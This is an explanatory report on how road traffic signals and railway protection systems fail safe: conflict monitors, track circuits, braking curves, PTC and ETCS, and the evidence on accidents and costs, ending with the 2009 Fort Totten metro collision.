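Once a monitor has tripped, the junction flashes until a technician fixes the problem. Power failures can also leave signals flashing. Santos and Esparza (2026), in *Power outages cause San Antonio traffic lights to flash for hours*, report that outages left 36 signals flashing red in March 2026, and that crews had to visit each junction to reset it. Crews had fixed most of the signals by noon on the Monday.

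The choice of safe state also varies. TxDOT calls for all-red flash, but *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, a specification from the traffic technology company Iteris, calls for flashing yellow on all sides, which tells drivers to take care but does not require them to stop.

### Crashes at dark and flashing signals

In *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Energy Back-Up Systems*, Wallace, Wojtowicz and colleagues (2009) examined more than 1,000 New York State crash reports from 2003 to 2007 in which police had listed a non-working traffic control device as a factor. From the descriptions, they attributed 310 crashes to a dark signal. They found another 58 at signals that were flashing after a power cut.

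Of the 310 crashes at dark signals, 77.7 per cent were right-angle collisions (between vehicles on crossing paths), compared with 17.8 per cent of all intersection crashes in the state. Police reported no injuries in 31.3 per cent of the dark-signal crashes. Drivers had usually noticed that the signal was out, but many said they were confused about who had right of way.

The way the researchers selected cases probably exaggerates the contrast. A right-angle crash at a dark junction is obviously connected to the missing signal, while a rear-end crash in the resulting queue might not be. The comparison group also includes junctions without signals. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole 60-percentage-point gap.

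The New York study did not measure how long signals were dark or how many vehicles passed through them, so its figures cannot show how much the risk rises. Older research that makes the problem look negligible has the same gap. A review of more than 26,000 crashes at signalised junctions in Ohio found only 17 in which a dark signal was a possible cause, or about 0.065 per cent. But if Ohio's signals were dark for less than about six hours a year on average, there would still have been more crashes per hour when they were dark than in normal operation.

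In *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes*, Harding, Tarr and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when California's utilities cut power to prevent wildfires in autumn 2019. They compared daily crashes in all 58 counties over 77 days. On days with the largest shutoffs by number of customers, the crash rate was 7 per cent lower than on days without any (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 12 per cent), although they had expected more crashes.

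This does not show that dark junctions are safe. The utilities had warned their customers, so many people may have stayed at home, and the researchers had no complete daily measure of driving. When they adjusted for motorway mileage instead of population, they found no significant difference. Each county's crash total also includes motorways and junctions that still had power, which could hide an increase at the dark ones.

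Storms cause a different problem, because they damage roads and signals at the same time. After an ice storm in 2023, crashes in Austin, Texas, rose to three times the previous year's level, according to the Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc hazards across Austin* (2023). Ice probably explains part of the rise, though the ambulance service still reported more collisions after the ice had melted. In *Traffic crashes, injuries at stoplights spiked in Houston area after Hurricane Beryl*, Zhang found that 12 people were severely injured at traffic lights in the week after the hurricane, when many signals were dark or flashing.

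There is better evidence on flashing signals from places that used to switch quiet junctions to flashing at night and then stopped. The main road had flashing yellow and the side road flashing red. *Safety Evaluation of Discontinuing Late-Night Flash Operations at Signalized Intersections* (2013) summarises four earlier studies of what happened when normal signals ran all night instead:

| Place | Junctions | Change in night crashes |
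|---|---|---|
| Oakland County, Michigan | 59 | 91 per cent fewer angle crashes |
| Winston-Salem, North Carolina | 19 | 78 per cent fewer right-angle crashes |
| Winston-Salem, later study | 12 | 35 per cent fewer crashes |
| North Carolina | 67 | 27 per cent fewer crashes |

The Michigan study and the earlier Winston-Salem study may overstate the benefit. If officials chose junctions after an unusually bad run of crashes, crashes there would probably have fallen anyway. The two later studies used a statistical method that corrects for this and found smaller reductions, although one covered few junctions and the other lacked data on traffic volumes. Their results imply that flashing had raised night crashes by about 37 to 54 per cent. The increase could be quite different for a malfunction in daytime, when traffic is heavier and all the signals may flash red.

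Backup power can prevent some of this harm. According to Harding and colleagues, batteries often last four to eight hours, and some power the full signal while others only make it flash red. California's 2019 shutoffs lasted 46 hours on average, so batteries alone would often have run out. Hillsborough County in Florida has installed solar-powered beacons that flash red when the signals fail, at a cost of $20,000 to $30,000 each.

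Fast repairs matter too. WKBW's *Some Buffalo traffic signals stay broken for weeks* describes a junction in Buffalo, New York, that had no working signal for about nine days in September 2026 after a car damaged the signal's pole. Two crashes happened there in that time, each with a reported injury. The city said repairs elsewhere were slow because it had to wait for parts and because manufacturers no longer make some of the old components.

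### What an intruder could change

Separating the optimiser from the safety layer also limits what an intruder could do. Someone who gained control of the central computer would have roughly the powers of an operator. They could choose unsuitable plans, give a busy road too little green time or break the coordination between junctions, which would mainly cause congestion. They should not be able to give green to crossing streams of traffic this way, because the monitor at each junction would set the lights flashing instead.

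This protection holds only if the intruder cannot also change the monitor or its table. Physical access to a cabinet could therefore be more dangerous than access to the central computer. The monitor's response can also do harm. An intruder who made many junctions flash would cause congestion and probably raise the risk of collisions, and crews might have to reset the junctions one at a time.

False traffic data would have much the same effect as a faulty detector. It could distort the green times, within the limits set by engineers, without tripping the monitor.

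Some junctions also broadcast the state of their lights to vehicles, so a false message could mislead a vehicle even when the lights are correct. The specification from Iteris covers this case with a check that compares the broadcasts with the displayed lights. If they disagree, the junction should stop broadcasting and switch its lights to flashing.

### Harm when nothing has failed

Signals can also contribute to danger even when all the equipment works as designed. SCATS controls more than 450 junctions in Doha, Qatar. Nader Nezhad and Mohammed (2026), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations*, combined its records with crash and violation data and short videos. They found a disproportionate number of red-light entries and near-misses at quiet times during one phase, which gives green to straight-ahead traffic from opposite directions. A conflict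 monitor would not trip, because those two movements are allowed to have green together.

The engineers' remedy was to skip this phase when traffic was light and give each direction its own green in turn. At most of the junctions, SCATS could do this only during set hours, typically 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays, and only when both approaches were below about 30 to 35 per cent saturation. On critical approaches, the engineers also added 3 to 4 seconds of all-red time to give late vehicles longer to clear the junction before other traffic got a green.

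The programme assessed 133 junctions. It introduced skipping at set hours at 98 of them, removed one or more risky phases permanently at 19, and left out 16 as unsuitable. Nader Nezhad and Mohammed then compared the treated junctions before and after the change, alongside comparison sites:

- Red-light entries per 1,000 cycles fell by about 18 per cent, while the comparison sites stayed broadly the same.
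- Near-misses per 10,000 vehicles fell by 15 to 20 per cent.
- Severe near-misses, with less than a second between vehicles by either of two measures, fell by more than 25 per cent.
- Average delay rose by 3 to 5 per cent.

These results are promising, but they do not show that the change prevented crashes. Near-misses are more frequent than crashes, so they give results sooner, but they measure safety only indirectly. The engineers changed the phases and the all-red time together, so we cannot tell how much skipping contributed. Risky junctions might also have improved anyway, as in the studies of late-night flashing. The paper gives no margins of error and leaves the effects on pedestrians and cyclists for later work.

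The original phase was legal and kept delay slightly lower, so neither the conflict monitor nor a measure of congestion would have flagged it. Engineers had to look at near-misses separately and then write a rule to reduce them, even though it slightly increased delay.

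## How does a railway keep trains apart automatically?

Drivers who reach a junction where the signals are out can usually see one another and stop in time. A train at 80 km/h needs almost 300 metres to stop, which is often further than anyone on board can see. The railway's equipment therefore detects each train, locks the route ahead, and slows the train behind early enough to keep them apart, by limiting its speed and, if necessary, applying the brakes.

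### Detecting a train through the rails

Most automatic railways have relied on the track circuit, an electrical circuit through the rails that shows whether a section of track is occupied. *Automatic Train Control Technology*, an appendix to a 1970s study for the US Congress, dates the track circuit's first use on a railway to 1872.

In the simplest version, a battery at one end of the section sends current along one rail to a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end, and the current returns along the other rail. While the section is empty, the current holds the relay up, and the relay's upper contacts light a green signal. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. Most of the current then flows through them instead of the relay, so the relay drops and its lower contacts light a red signal.

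A section of track shows as clear only while current reaches the relay. A broken rail or a blown fuse can stop the current, according to Network Rail's *Track circuits explained*, and so can a cut cable, according to Rail Engineer's *Train detection*. In each case the relay drops, as it would for a train, and the section shows as occupied. If the signal lamp has also lost power, the signal goes dark, and the rules require drivers to treat a dark signal as red.

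Engineers could have built the circuit the other way round, so that a train completed it and current meant "occupied". That design would work equally well while the wiring was intact, but a broken wire would make an occupied section show as clear.

The relay could still stick in the upper position. To prevent this, designers use gravity instead of a spring to pull it down, and make some of its contacts from carbon, which cannot weld together. The appendix treats the remaining risk as practically zero.

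A track circuit can also detect some broken rails before a train reaches them. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Track circuit requirements* require track circuits to detect broken rails, with some exceptions.

The drawback is that harmless faults also stop trains. The Washington Metro's control centre computer raised about 5,000 alarms a week for track circuits that seemed to show a train where there was none, according to the US accident investigator's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (NTSB, 2010). About 100 of the system's roughly 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms.

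### Locking the route

Where tracks join or cross, a clear section is not enough, because another train may be about to enter it from another track. The interlocking must determine which train may go before either gets permission.

When a controller requests a route from a side platform onto the main line, the interlocking first checks that the track is clear and that no conflicting route has been given to another train. It then moves the points, and it clears the signal only after detectors confirm that the points are fully across and locked. It holds the points in place until the train has passed over them. In many relay interlockings, a relay locks the route when it loses power, so a power cut leaves the points locked.

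An interlocking stops conflicting signals from appearing at all, whereas a conflict monitor at a road junction reacts only after they have appeared.

### Fixed blocks and speed codes

Railways traditionally keep trains apart on plain track by dividing the line into fixed blocks, each with its own track circuit. On the Washington Metro, the blocks ranged from 39 to 1,565 feet (12 to 477 metres) in length.

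The block immediately behind a train gets a speed command of zero. The next block back may get an intermediate speed, and the one behind that may get the same speed or a higher one. Designers choose the commands and block lengths together, so that a train entering any block has room to slow to the commanded speed before the block ends.

The rails can also carry these commands to the train. In one method, trackside equipment switches the track circuit's current on and off at a set rate, typically 75, 120 or 180 times a minute, and each rate stands for a different speed. Coils under the front of the train pick up the pulses, and onboard equipment decodes them. In Washington, a train that received no command had to treat its limit as 0 mph, so a lost signal would also stop the train.

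Fixed blocks waste space because a track circuit cannot show where in the block the train is. If the rear of a train is 280 metres into a 300-metre block, the train behind must still stop before the block begins.

### Moving limits

Communications-based train control (CBTC) reduces this waste by having trains report their positions by radio. In the system described in 2016 slides from RATP, the Paris transport operator, each train sends its position to a computer responsible for its zone of the line. That computer also exchanges information with the interlocking, and it sends back a limit that the train must not pass. A computer on the train then works out a safe speed profile up to that limit.

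The limit for the train behind moves forward with the train in front, which is why engineers call this a moving block. In the example above, if the limit were 30 metres behind the front train instead of at the start of its block, the second train could come 250 metres closer.

A track circuit that loses its signal shows its section as occupied, but in a radio system, a train that loses its connection stops reporting its position. The zone computer must therefore store the train's last reported position and keep other trains away from anywhere it could have gone since.

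Older "check-in/check-out" systems, which recorded each train as it entered and left a block, also depended on stored records. *Automatic Train Control Technology* explains that city railways did not use this method as their main form of detection because a power cut could erase the record, and staff then had to locate every train in the affected area before service could safely resume. The same problem arises when a CBTC computer loses its record of train positions, and many CBTC lines keep some track circuits or other trackside detectors as a backup.

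### Working out when to brake

Train protection works backwards from the point where the train must stop. The distance it needs is

d = v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the train's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the rate at which they slow the train.

At 80 km/h, a train covers 22.2 metres a second. With a delay of 2 seconds, it travels 44 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 1 m/s² then takes another 247 metres, for a total of 291 metres.

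The computer can also run this calculation the other way, to find the highest speed from which the train could still stop in the distance left:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

These speeds, plotted against distance, form the braking curve. The computer keeps comparing the train's actual speed with the curve and applies the brakes if the train goes above it. The European Train Control System (ETCS) and Positive Train Control (PTC) in the United States make this kind of calculation on main lines.

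In practice, none of these inputs is exact. Rails may be wet, the train may be slightly further along than it calculates, and it may still be accelerating when the limit changes. Engineers therefore assume weaker brakes than the train normally has and aim to stop short of the limit. Suppose they count on only 0.8 m/s² and add 20 metres for errors in position. Braking then takes 309 metres instead of 247, and the total rises to 373 metres. These margins are only illustrative, but they show how the curve changes on a line with a speed limit of 80 km/h:

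| Distance to the limit | Highest speed without a margin | Highest speed with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 373 m | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 291 m | 80 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 200 m | 65 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 100 m | 44 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 50 m | 30 km/h | 20 km/h |

The extra 82 metres reduce the line's capacity. At 80 km/h a train takes 3.7 seconds to cover them, so each train has to follow that much further behind the one in front. On a line with 300-metre blocks, the basic stopping distance would just fit into one block. Adding the margin would make it too long, so the railway would have to slow trains to about 70 km/h one block earlier.

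A delay in braking can matter as much as the strength of the brakes. In the NTSB's simulation of the 2009 collision near Fort Totten station in Washington, emergency braking as soon as the stopped train was fully visible would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph. Braking 3 seconds later would have left it at about 44 mph.

### Protection, driving and supervision in Washington

The Washington Metro's designers divided automatic train control into three subsystems in the early 1970s, and the NTSB describes what each one did.

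The protection system detected trains, controlled the interlockings and set the maximum safe speed. Equipment in rooms along the line generated the speed commands based on the state of the track ahead, and staff in the central control room could not change them.

Supervision handled routes and the timetable. If a train reached a station early or late, a central computer could send it a different running speed, and staff could change how long it waited at the platform.

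The automatic driving system started the train, held its speed and stopped it at the platform. About 2,700 feet (820 metres) before the middle of the platform, the train passed over a coil between the rails that triggered its stopping routine. Further coils corrected its estimate of the distance left.

The driving subsystem always followed the lowest of three speeds: the protection limit, the speed set by supervision, and the speed needed to stop at the next station. If these were 55, 45 and 30 mph, the train would run at 30. A mistake by supervision could make the train late but could not raise the protection limit.

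Operators could also drive by hand while protection continued to enforce the speed limit, so protection did not depend on automatic driving.

Because of this separation, engineers can build the driving function less rigorously than the protection function. Protection should catch dangerous driving errors, and other errors mostly make the ride worse or the train late. Driving software also needs frequent tuning for comfort, energy use and punctuality, which would be slow and expensive if every change had to meet the standard for protection.

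Protection functions usually have to meet SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, which is associated with each function failing dangerously less than once per hundred million hours (about 11,400 years) of operation. Engineers sometimes use mathematical proofs about the software to support the claim that a function meets this level.

The argument holds only if protection can catch every dangerous driving error. If both functions take the train's speed from the same faulty sensor, both will be wrong. Speed limits also don't stop doors from opening away from a platform, and in Washington the protection subsystem also controlled the doors. The NTSB calls both the protection and the driving subsystems there "vital", meaning safety-critical. So separation allows a railway to use a less rigorous driving function, but not every railway has necessarily done so.

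### What fail-safe design takes for granted

A fail-safe system can be relied on to stop trains only for the kinds of fault its designers anticipated. Washington's transit authority commissioned a 1980 study of events that could lead to a collision, but the NTSB found that the study did not examine failures inside the track circuits. There was therefore no plan for dealing with them.

Train detection fails safely when a broken wire removes the signal, but a false signal can make an occupied track look clear, as happened at Fort Totten. The receivers in Washington accepted any signal with the right strength and pattern. The NTSB found that worn, rippled rails could make the current arc between wheel and rail, producing interference that a receiver might accept as valid. The transit authority's engineers considered the interference harmless because it ended when the train stopped, but the NTSB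 wanted a full safety analysis.

Designers can reduce this risk by checking whether successive readings are consistent. BART, the metro in the San Francisco Bay Area, added a backup that keeps a section marked as occupied until the train is detected two sections further on. If a circuit fails to detect the train, the backup still keeps the following train out of that section. Designers can add such a backup only if they foresee that a train could disappear from detection.

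An on-board computer also needs correct data on where the slopes and speed limits are. A 2 per cent downhill slope takes about 0.2 m/s² off the braking rate, so the train in the earlier example would need about 353 metres to stop instead of 291. If the slope were missing from the data and the braking curve had no margin, the train would run about 60 metres past its limit, even with the computer and brakes working as designed.

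Finally, maintenance has to preserve the design, and the wiring fault at South Wingfield is one case where it did not. Near Fort Totten, the NTSB found rusted boxes in which old wires from a telephone system that was no longer needed lay close to the track circuit connections. The wires played no part in the collision, but they could have given the detection current a path around a train's wheels, making an occupied section look clear.

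### The record of driverless metros

By the end of 2023, driverless lines made up 14 per cent of the world's metro lines, according to UITP. Their total length had grown by 75 per cent since 2020, and two-thirds of it was in the Asia-Pacific region. Shanghai then had the longest driverless network, at 174 km. Riyadh has since overtaken it with 176 km, according to Hilotin's *List*, a 2025 ranking in Gulf News.

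Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found 1,686 km in 2023, much less than the other count of 2,279 km. The two counts probably use different definitions or cut-off dates. UITP and Roland Berger expected projects already under way to bring their total above 3,400 km by 2030.

UITP's figures do not include accidents, so they cannot be used to calculate a worldwide accident rate. An older trade article, Intelligent Transport's *Championing the case for automated metros*, claims that the only serious operating accident on a driverless metro had been in Osaka, where a train hit the buffers. That count excludes accidents at platforms and on the track, where driverless trains can still kill people.

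*Rapport annuel 2024* (Fasquel, 2025), a report for France's national safety agency, STRMTG, counts 14 driverless lines, which ran 53 per cent of the country's metro train-kilometres in 2024. The metros and Paris regional lines that the agency covers had no collisions between trains in 105 million km that year. The agency recorded none in 93 million km in 2019 (STRMTG, 2020) and one in 85 million km in 2020 (STRMTG, 2021).

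These totals combine driverless trains with trains that have drivers. In 2024, the driverless lines covered about 49 million km and trains with drivers about 56 million km, both without a collision. With no collisions in 49 million km, the true rate could be as high as about one per 16 million km, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. One year of French data is far too little to show which kind of line has the lower collision rate.

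Other kinds of accident are also hard to compare. Fasquel warns that the networks differ so much in their trains, platforms and ways of operating that ranking them by safety would be meaningless. Driverless lines are often newer and more likely to have platform doors, so a lower accident rate on them would not necessarily be due to automatic driving.

Most accidents in the French figures have little to do with keeping trains apart. In 2024, about 94 per cent of the 1,359 recorded events were falls inside trains, people struck or trapped by doors, or falls from the platform onto the track or into the gap beside the train. Four people died, not counting suicides.

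*Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that a platform door trapped a passenger on Line 15 and a train then struck and killed her. Software wrote the summary, which attributes the accident to a "malfunction or operational error", so the cause remains unclear. The database's "AI" label is not evidence that the line used a learned controller.

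## Did automatic protection prevent the accidents it was introduced to stop?

Automatic protection has probably prevented some main-line collisions and derailments, but fewer than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Main-line drivers worked for generations with signals they could miss or ignore, and many railways added automatic braking only recently, so accident figures exist for both periods. But in the United States, main-line collisions had fallen by about 90 per cent before the railways finished installing automatic braking.

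### What American law requires

Positive Train Control (PTC) leaves a person driving, and slows or stops the train if that person does not act in time. The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made it compulsory on many lines. As the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* notes, the law does not describe the system in technical terms. It sets out what the system must achieve, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* lists the accidents that it must prevent:

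- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering a work zone without permission
- trains running through a switch (the American term for points) left in the wrong position

PTC does not prevent collisions with cars at level crossings or derailments caused by broken wheels. The law also requires PTC only on lines where the largest freight railways carry heavy traffic that includes poisonous gases, and on lines with regular passenger trains, though some passenger lines are exempt. The NTSB warned in September 2018 testimony, reposted by Metroforensics (2018), that Amtrak passengers would have less protection in places such as Topeka, Kansas, and Portland, Maine.

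### How ETCS gives permission to move

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the standard protection system for Europe's main lines. It gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. It also sends the speed limits and slopes along the way, which the train's computer needs to calculate the braking curve. ETCS levels differ in how the authority reaches the train and how the railway locates trains.

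| Level | How the authority reaches the train | How the railway locates trains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transponders in the track, usually near signals | Track circuits, or devices that count axles in and out of a section |
| 2 | Radio, from a control centre beside the line | The same trackside equipment |
| 3, which the current specification treats as part of level 2 | Radio | Trains report their position and confirm that no carriages have come loose |

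The main practical difference between levels 1 and 2 is how soon a train receives authority to continue. If a signal clears while a level 1 train is still 500 metres from the next transponder, the train may have to keep slowing down until it gets there. Under level 2, the new authority can arrive by radio at once.

ETCS at every level enforces only the limits it has received, so when temporary speed restriction data was lost on Britain's Cambrian Line, ETCS could not enforce those restrictions.

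### From Chatsworth to the 2020 deadline

The NTSB first called for automatic train control after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Congress did not act on this for almost 40 years, until a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on at Chatsworth, California, on 12 September 2008. Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety* that the collision killed 25 people and injured 135, and that the commuter train's driver had been texting on duty. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, passed later in 2008, required automatic train control by the end of 2015.

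The railways missed the original deadline. According to CNN (2019), they repeatedly asked for more time because of the expense and technical difficulty. In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed railways that had made enough progress to take until the end of 2020.

People kept dying in accidents of the kind the law covered. In May 2015, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia too fast and derailed, killing eight people. In December 2017, another Amtrak train derailed on a curve at DuPont, south of Seattle. Inquirer News' *298 die in US rail crashes that could've been prevented* reports that the crash killed three people and that the route had just opened without PTC.

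Installing the equipment also created a temporary risk. In February 2018, a passenger train ran through a wrongly set switch at Cayce, South Carolina, and hit a freight train, killing two crew members. Workers had shut down the signals there to install PTC.

The railways completed the required 57,536 route miles on 29 December 2020. By 2024, PTC covered nearly 59,000.

### How many American accidents did PTC prevent?

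The best-known figure comes from NTSB (2021), which counts 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, from Darien in 1969 to Carey, Ohio, in 2019. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883, or about three accidents and six deaths a year. The count relies on investigators' judgments about past accidents and does not measure what happened once PTC was running.

Such judgements can overstate what the system can prevent. The Federal Railroad Administration's list of recent preventable accidents, reported in the railway magazine Trains (2021), includes a fatal rear-end collision near Truxton, Arizona, in 2018. In the same article, the agency's outgoing head, Ron Batory, says future versions of PTC should be able to prevent low-speed collisions like that one. This implies that the installed version might not have stopped it.

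The magazine also gives the number of main-line collisions recorded by the agency in selected years:

| Year | Main-line collisions |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 244 |
| 1985 | 100 |
| 1995 | 77 |
| 2005 | 79 |
| 2015 | 19 |
| 2020 (preliminary) | 4 |

Most of this fall cannot be due to PTC, because it came before 2015, when the railways were still years from finishing installation. Batory credits better training, more disciplined operations, smaller crews and the end of "train orders", an older way of giving crews written permission to proceed.

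The last few years of data are more favourable to PTC. According to the article, collisions fell by 91 per cent between 1975 and 2018, which implies about 22 in 2018, slightly more than in 2015. They then fell to 4 by 2020, as the railways brought PTC into use. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, though the pandemic also reduced traffic in 2020. PTC might account for up to 18 fewer collisions a year, compared with an earlier fall of about 220. The data need some caution because the article gives a total of 588 collisions from 1975 to 2020, but the six years in the table alone add up to 523. The total probably covers only selected years.

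Broader accident rates are weaker evidence of PTC's effect. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that train accidents, excluding those at level crossings, fell 38 per cent, from 4.139 per million miles in 2005 to 2.554 in 2025. These figures include many accidents that PTC was never meant to prevent. The timing of the fall also does not match PTC's introduction well. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* reports a 14 per cent fall in 2025 alone, five years after the railways finished installing PTC on the required lines.

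Rad and colleagues found that only 232 of the 10,598 accidents in the federal data from 2018 to 2022 happened with PTC in effect. This is weak evidence that PTC prevents accidents, because they did not adjust for how much traffic ran under PTC, and many accidents happen in yards and on other tracks that do not have it.

They also found that mechanical and electrical failures caused a larger share of accidents under PTC, and human error a smaller one. We would expect this if PTC prevented human errors and changed nothing else. Suppose a railway has 100 accidents, of which 40 are due to human error and 30 to equipment. If PTC prevents half of the human-error accidents, 80 accidents remain, and the same 30 equipment accidents rise from 30 to 37.5 per cent of the total.

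### Separating protection from the general trend in Europe

The European record is longer, and it lets us compare accidents that automatic protection would be expected to prevent with those it mostly would not. When a train runs past a red signal, this is usually called a signal passed at danger. One such accident killed 31 people at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999.

ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) summarises a study by Andrew Evans of Imperial College London. Collisions, derailments and the resulting deaths fell by about 6 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019. Signals passed at danger caused 40 per cent of the accidents in the 1990s but 21 per cent in the 2010s, and Evans attributes the change to the spread of train protection.

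A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement this could explain. If there were 100 accidents for a given amount of traffic in the 1990s, a fall of 6 per cent a year would leave 29 after 20 years.

| Cause | 1990s | 2010s | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals passed at danger | 40 | 6 | 85 per cent |
| Everything else | 60 | 23 | 62 per cent |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 71 per cent |

If accidents at red signals had fallen only as fast as other accidents, about 15 would have remained instead of 6. The difference of 9 is about an eighth of the total fall of 71. Protection could have contributed more than this, because some systems also prevent derailments from speeding, which are under "everything else" in the table. It could have contributed less, because better signal layouts and driver training also make drivers less likely to pass a red signal.

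Another summary of Evans's work, from the British transport safety council PACTS, casts doubt on this calculation. It reports that the broad causes of fatal accidents in Europe had stayed in about the same proportions over the long term, so safety had improved for all of them. If so, the data would show no extra effect from protection. The two summaries may cover different periods or group causes differently, but they cannot both be used as evidence that protection caused the improvement.

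British figures are more consistent with protection having reduced accidents. PACTS reports that collisions, derailments and overruns per train-kilometre fell by 7.2 per cent a year over the long term, while collisions between trains and road vehicles, which train protection does not prevent, fell by 3.6 per cent. But collisions with road vehicles depend heavily on what road users do, so the difference between the two rates does not measure the effect of protection.

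European trains still pass red signals, and the European Union Agency for Railways' *Safety Overview 2023* (2023) found no recent fall in the number of these incidents. There were more cases in which the train also passed the danger point, where it could hit something, though these made up less than a quarter of all cases in 2021. Good protection should reduce these cases in particular, because it should stop a train before that point. The agency warns that some countries collect such data differently, so part of the increase may not be real.

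ETCS is also still missing from most of Europe's network. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Third ERTMS Work Plan*, it covered 12,400 km at the end of 2024, about 10 per cent of the trans-European transport network, and 19 per cent of the vehicle fleet had it. European law requires it on the core of that network by 2030. Railway PRO's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU* cites an estimate that 18,000 vehicles will have it by then. Railways would have to equip about 1,550 vehicles a year to reach that number from 8,730, but they averaged 850 a year from 2021 to 2024.

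ETCS coverage varies greatly between countries. EU Reporter's *EU railways* (2026) gives 2025 figures of 100 per cent for Luxembourg, 90.3 per cent for Belgium and 3.2 per cent for Germany. Many lines without ETCS have older national protection systems, so ETCS coverage is a poor measure of how much protection a country has.

### What did each life saved cost?

Rad and colleagues put the American industry's investment in PTC at $14 billion. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) says the US transport department had paid out roughly $3.4 billion for it since 2008. The two figures may overlap, because the government's support included loans.

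If the equipment lasts 25 years and prevents every death of the kind the NTSB counted, it would save about 150 lives at the long-term average of six deaths a year, at a cost of around $90 million each. In the decade after the 2008 law, the rate was about three a year (29 deaths in the NTSB's September 2018 testimony), which would raise the cost per life saved to about $190 million. Including Chatsworth, which happened just before the law passed, would lower it to about $100 million, so a single bad crash can change the estimate by almost half.

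All these figures are far above the value American regulators normally assign to preventing a death. They leave out running costs, which would make PTC look worse, and injuries, which would make it look better. Property damage makes little difference, because the NTSB put the total for all the preventable crashes from 1969 to May 2015 at under $385 million.

Past deaths may also understate the benefit. Congress chose many of the freight lines because they carry poisonous gases, and a collision that released them in a town could kill far more people than any crash on the NTSB's list. The case for PTC on these lines rests largely on preventing such a disaster, which is too rare to show up in average death counts.

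Canada may be able to get part of the benefit at lower cost. Its planned system has four levels, from warnings for the crew to full enforcement with new trackside equipment, and the government intends to match the level to the risk on each line. Rad and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents from 2007 to 2016, which found that the highest level could have prevented only 5.96 per cent of them and the lowest, apparently, 3.55 per cent. The lowest level would therefore prevent about 60 per cent as many incidents as the highest, although this comparison counts incidents, not deaths.

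### When PTC is not working

In 2021, the Federal Railroad Administration put PTC's reliability at well over 99 per cent. But the agency's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) reports that PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023, or roughly three trains a day. Railways also voluntarily reported eight outages that year, each affecting several trains.

A train on which PTC fails to start is generally not allowed to leave, so these failures mostly disrupt service rather than reduce safety. If the system fails on the way, the train may continue at a lower speed. The federal rule, eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, sets that limit at 59 mph for passenger trains and 49 mph for most freight trains on lines with ordinary block signals.

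In 2024, the agency proposed letting trains run under these limits for the first 24 hours of a wider outage. After that, trains would have to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and never faster than 20 mph. Railways supported the proposal, but unions feared it could delay repairs. As of July 2026, the rule did not include it, but the agency can still make exceptions. When servers failed on two connected Florida railways in December 2025, the agency let trains run without PTC for several days under speed limits, according to PolicyRisk (2025).

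### Collisions that PTC still allows

The same low-speed rule applies when a train has permission to enter track that another train may already occupy. PTC can enforce the 20 mph limit there, but in this mode it does not detect standing trains or wrongly set switches, so the crew has to look out for them.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 in which crews appear to have broken the restricted speed rule or disobeyed related signals. In five of them, the train was going 20 mph or less, so enforcing the 20 mph limit would not have prevented the collision. One of these five, at 17 mph, injured passengers and crew.

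The agency's findings are preliminary, but it suspects that some crews assume the speed PTC allows is safe, which is true only if they can see far enough ahead. A crew that can see 20 car lengths of clear track must be able to stop within 10, so on a curve, in fog or with a heavy train, it may have to go much slower than 20 mph.

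## Why have trains collided or lost protection when automatic control failed?

In the failures that investigators have explained in most detail, the equipment supplied wrong information that looked valid, so nothing triggered the safe state. In 2009, near Fort Totten station in Washington, a track circuit showed an occupied section as vacant, and automatic control drove one train into another. In 2017, trains on the Cambrian Line in Wales ran without temporary speed restrictions while a control-centre screen showed the restrictions as loaded.

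### How a train disappeared near Fort Totten

On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, three Washington Metro trains were running close together towards Fort Totten. Train 110 was in front, followed by train 214 and then train 112. The operator of train 214 was driving manually, against the rules. Train 112 was under automatic control, with an operator in the cab.

The NTSB reconstructed the last minute and a half before the collision from signalling records. At 4:56:41 p.m., the speed command for train 112 dropped from 55 mph to zero because train 214 was ahead, and train 112 stopped about 22 seconds later. Train 214 then moved completely onto section B2-304, which was 738 feet (225 metres) long, and the section's track circuit failed to detect it. The line ahead of train 112 now appeared clear, so at 4:57:20 the protection system sent train 112 a command of 55 mph, and the train set off automatically.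 Less than 50 seconds later, it hit train 214 at about 49 mph.

The collision killed nine people on train 112, including the operator, who had pressed the emergency brake button. Emergency services took 52 people to hospital. The crash left no survivable space along about 84 per cent of the front car's length. In 2006, the NTSB had asked the transit authority to retire cars of this type early or strengthen them, so the death toll reflects weak cars as well as the control failure.

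A normal safeguard helped cause the accident. The track sent speed commands to a train only in sections that detected it, and a train without a command had to treat its speed limit as zero. When the track no longer detected train 214, the train lost its speed command and had to stop in the one section where the system could not protect it from the train behind.

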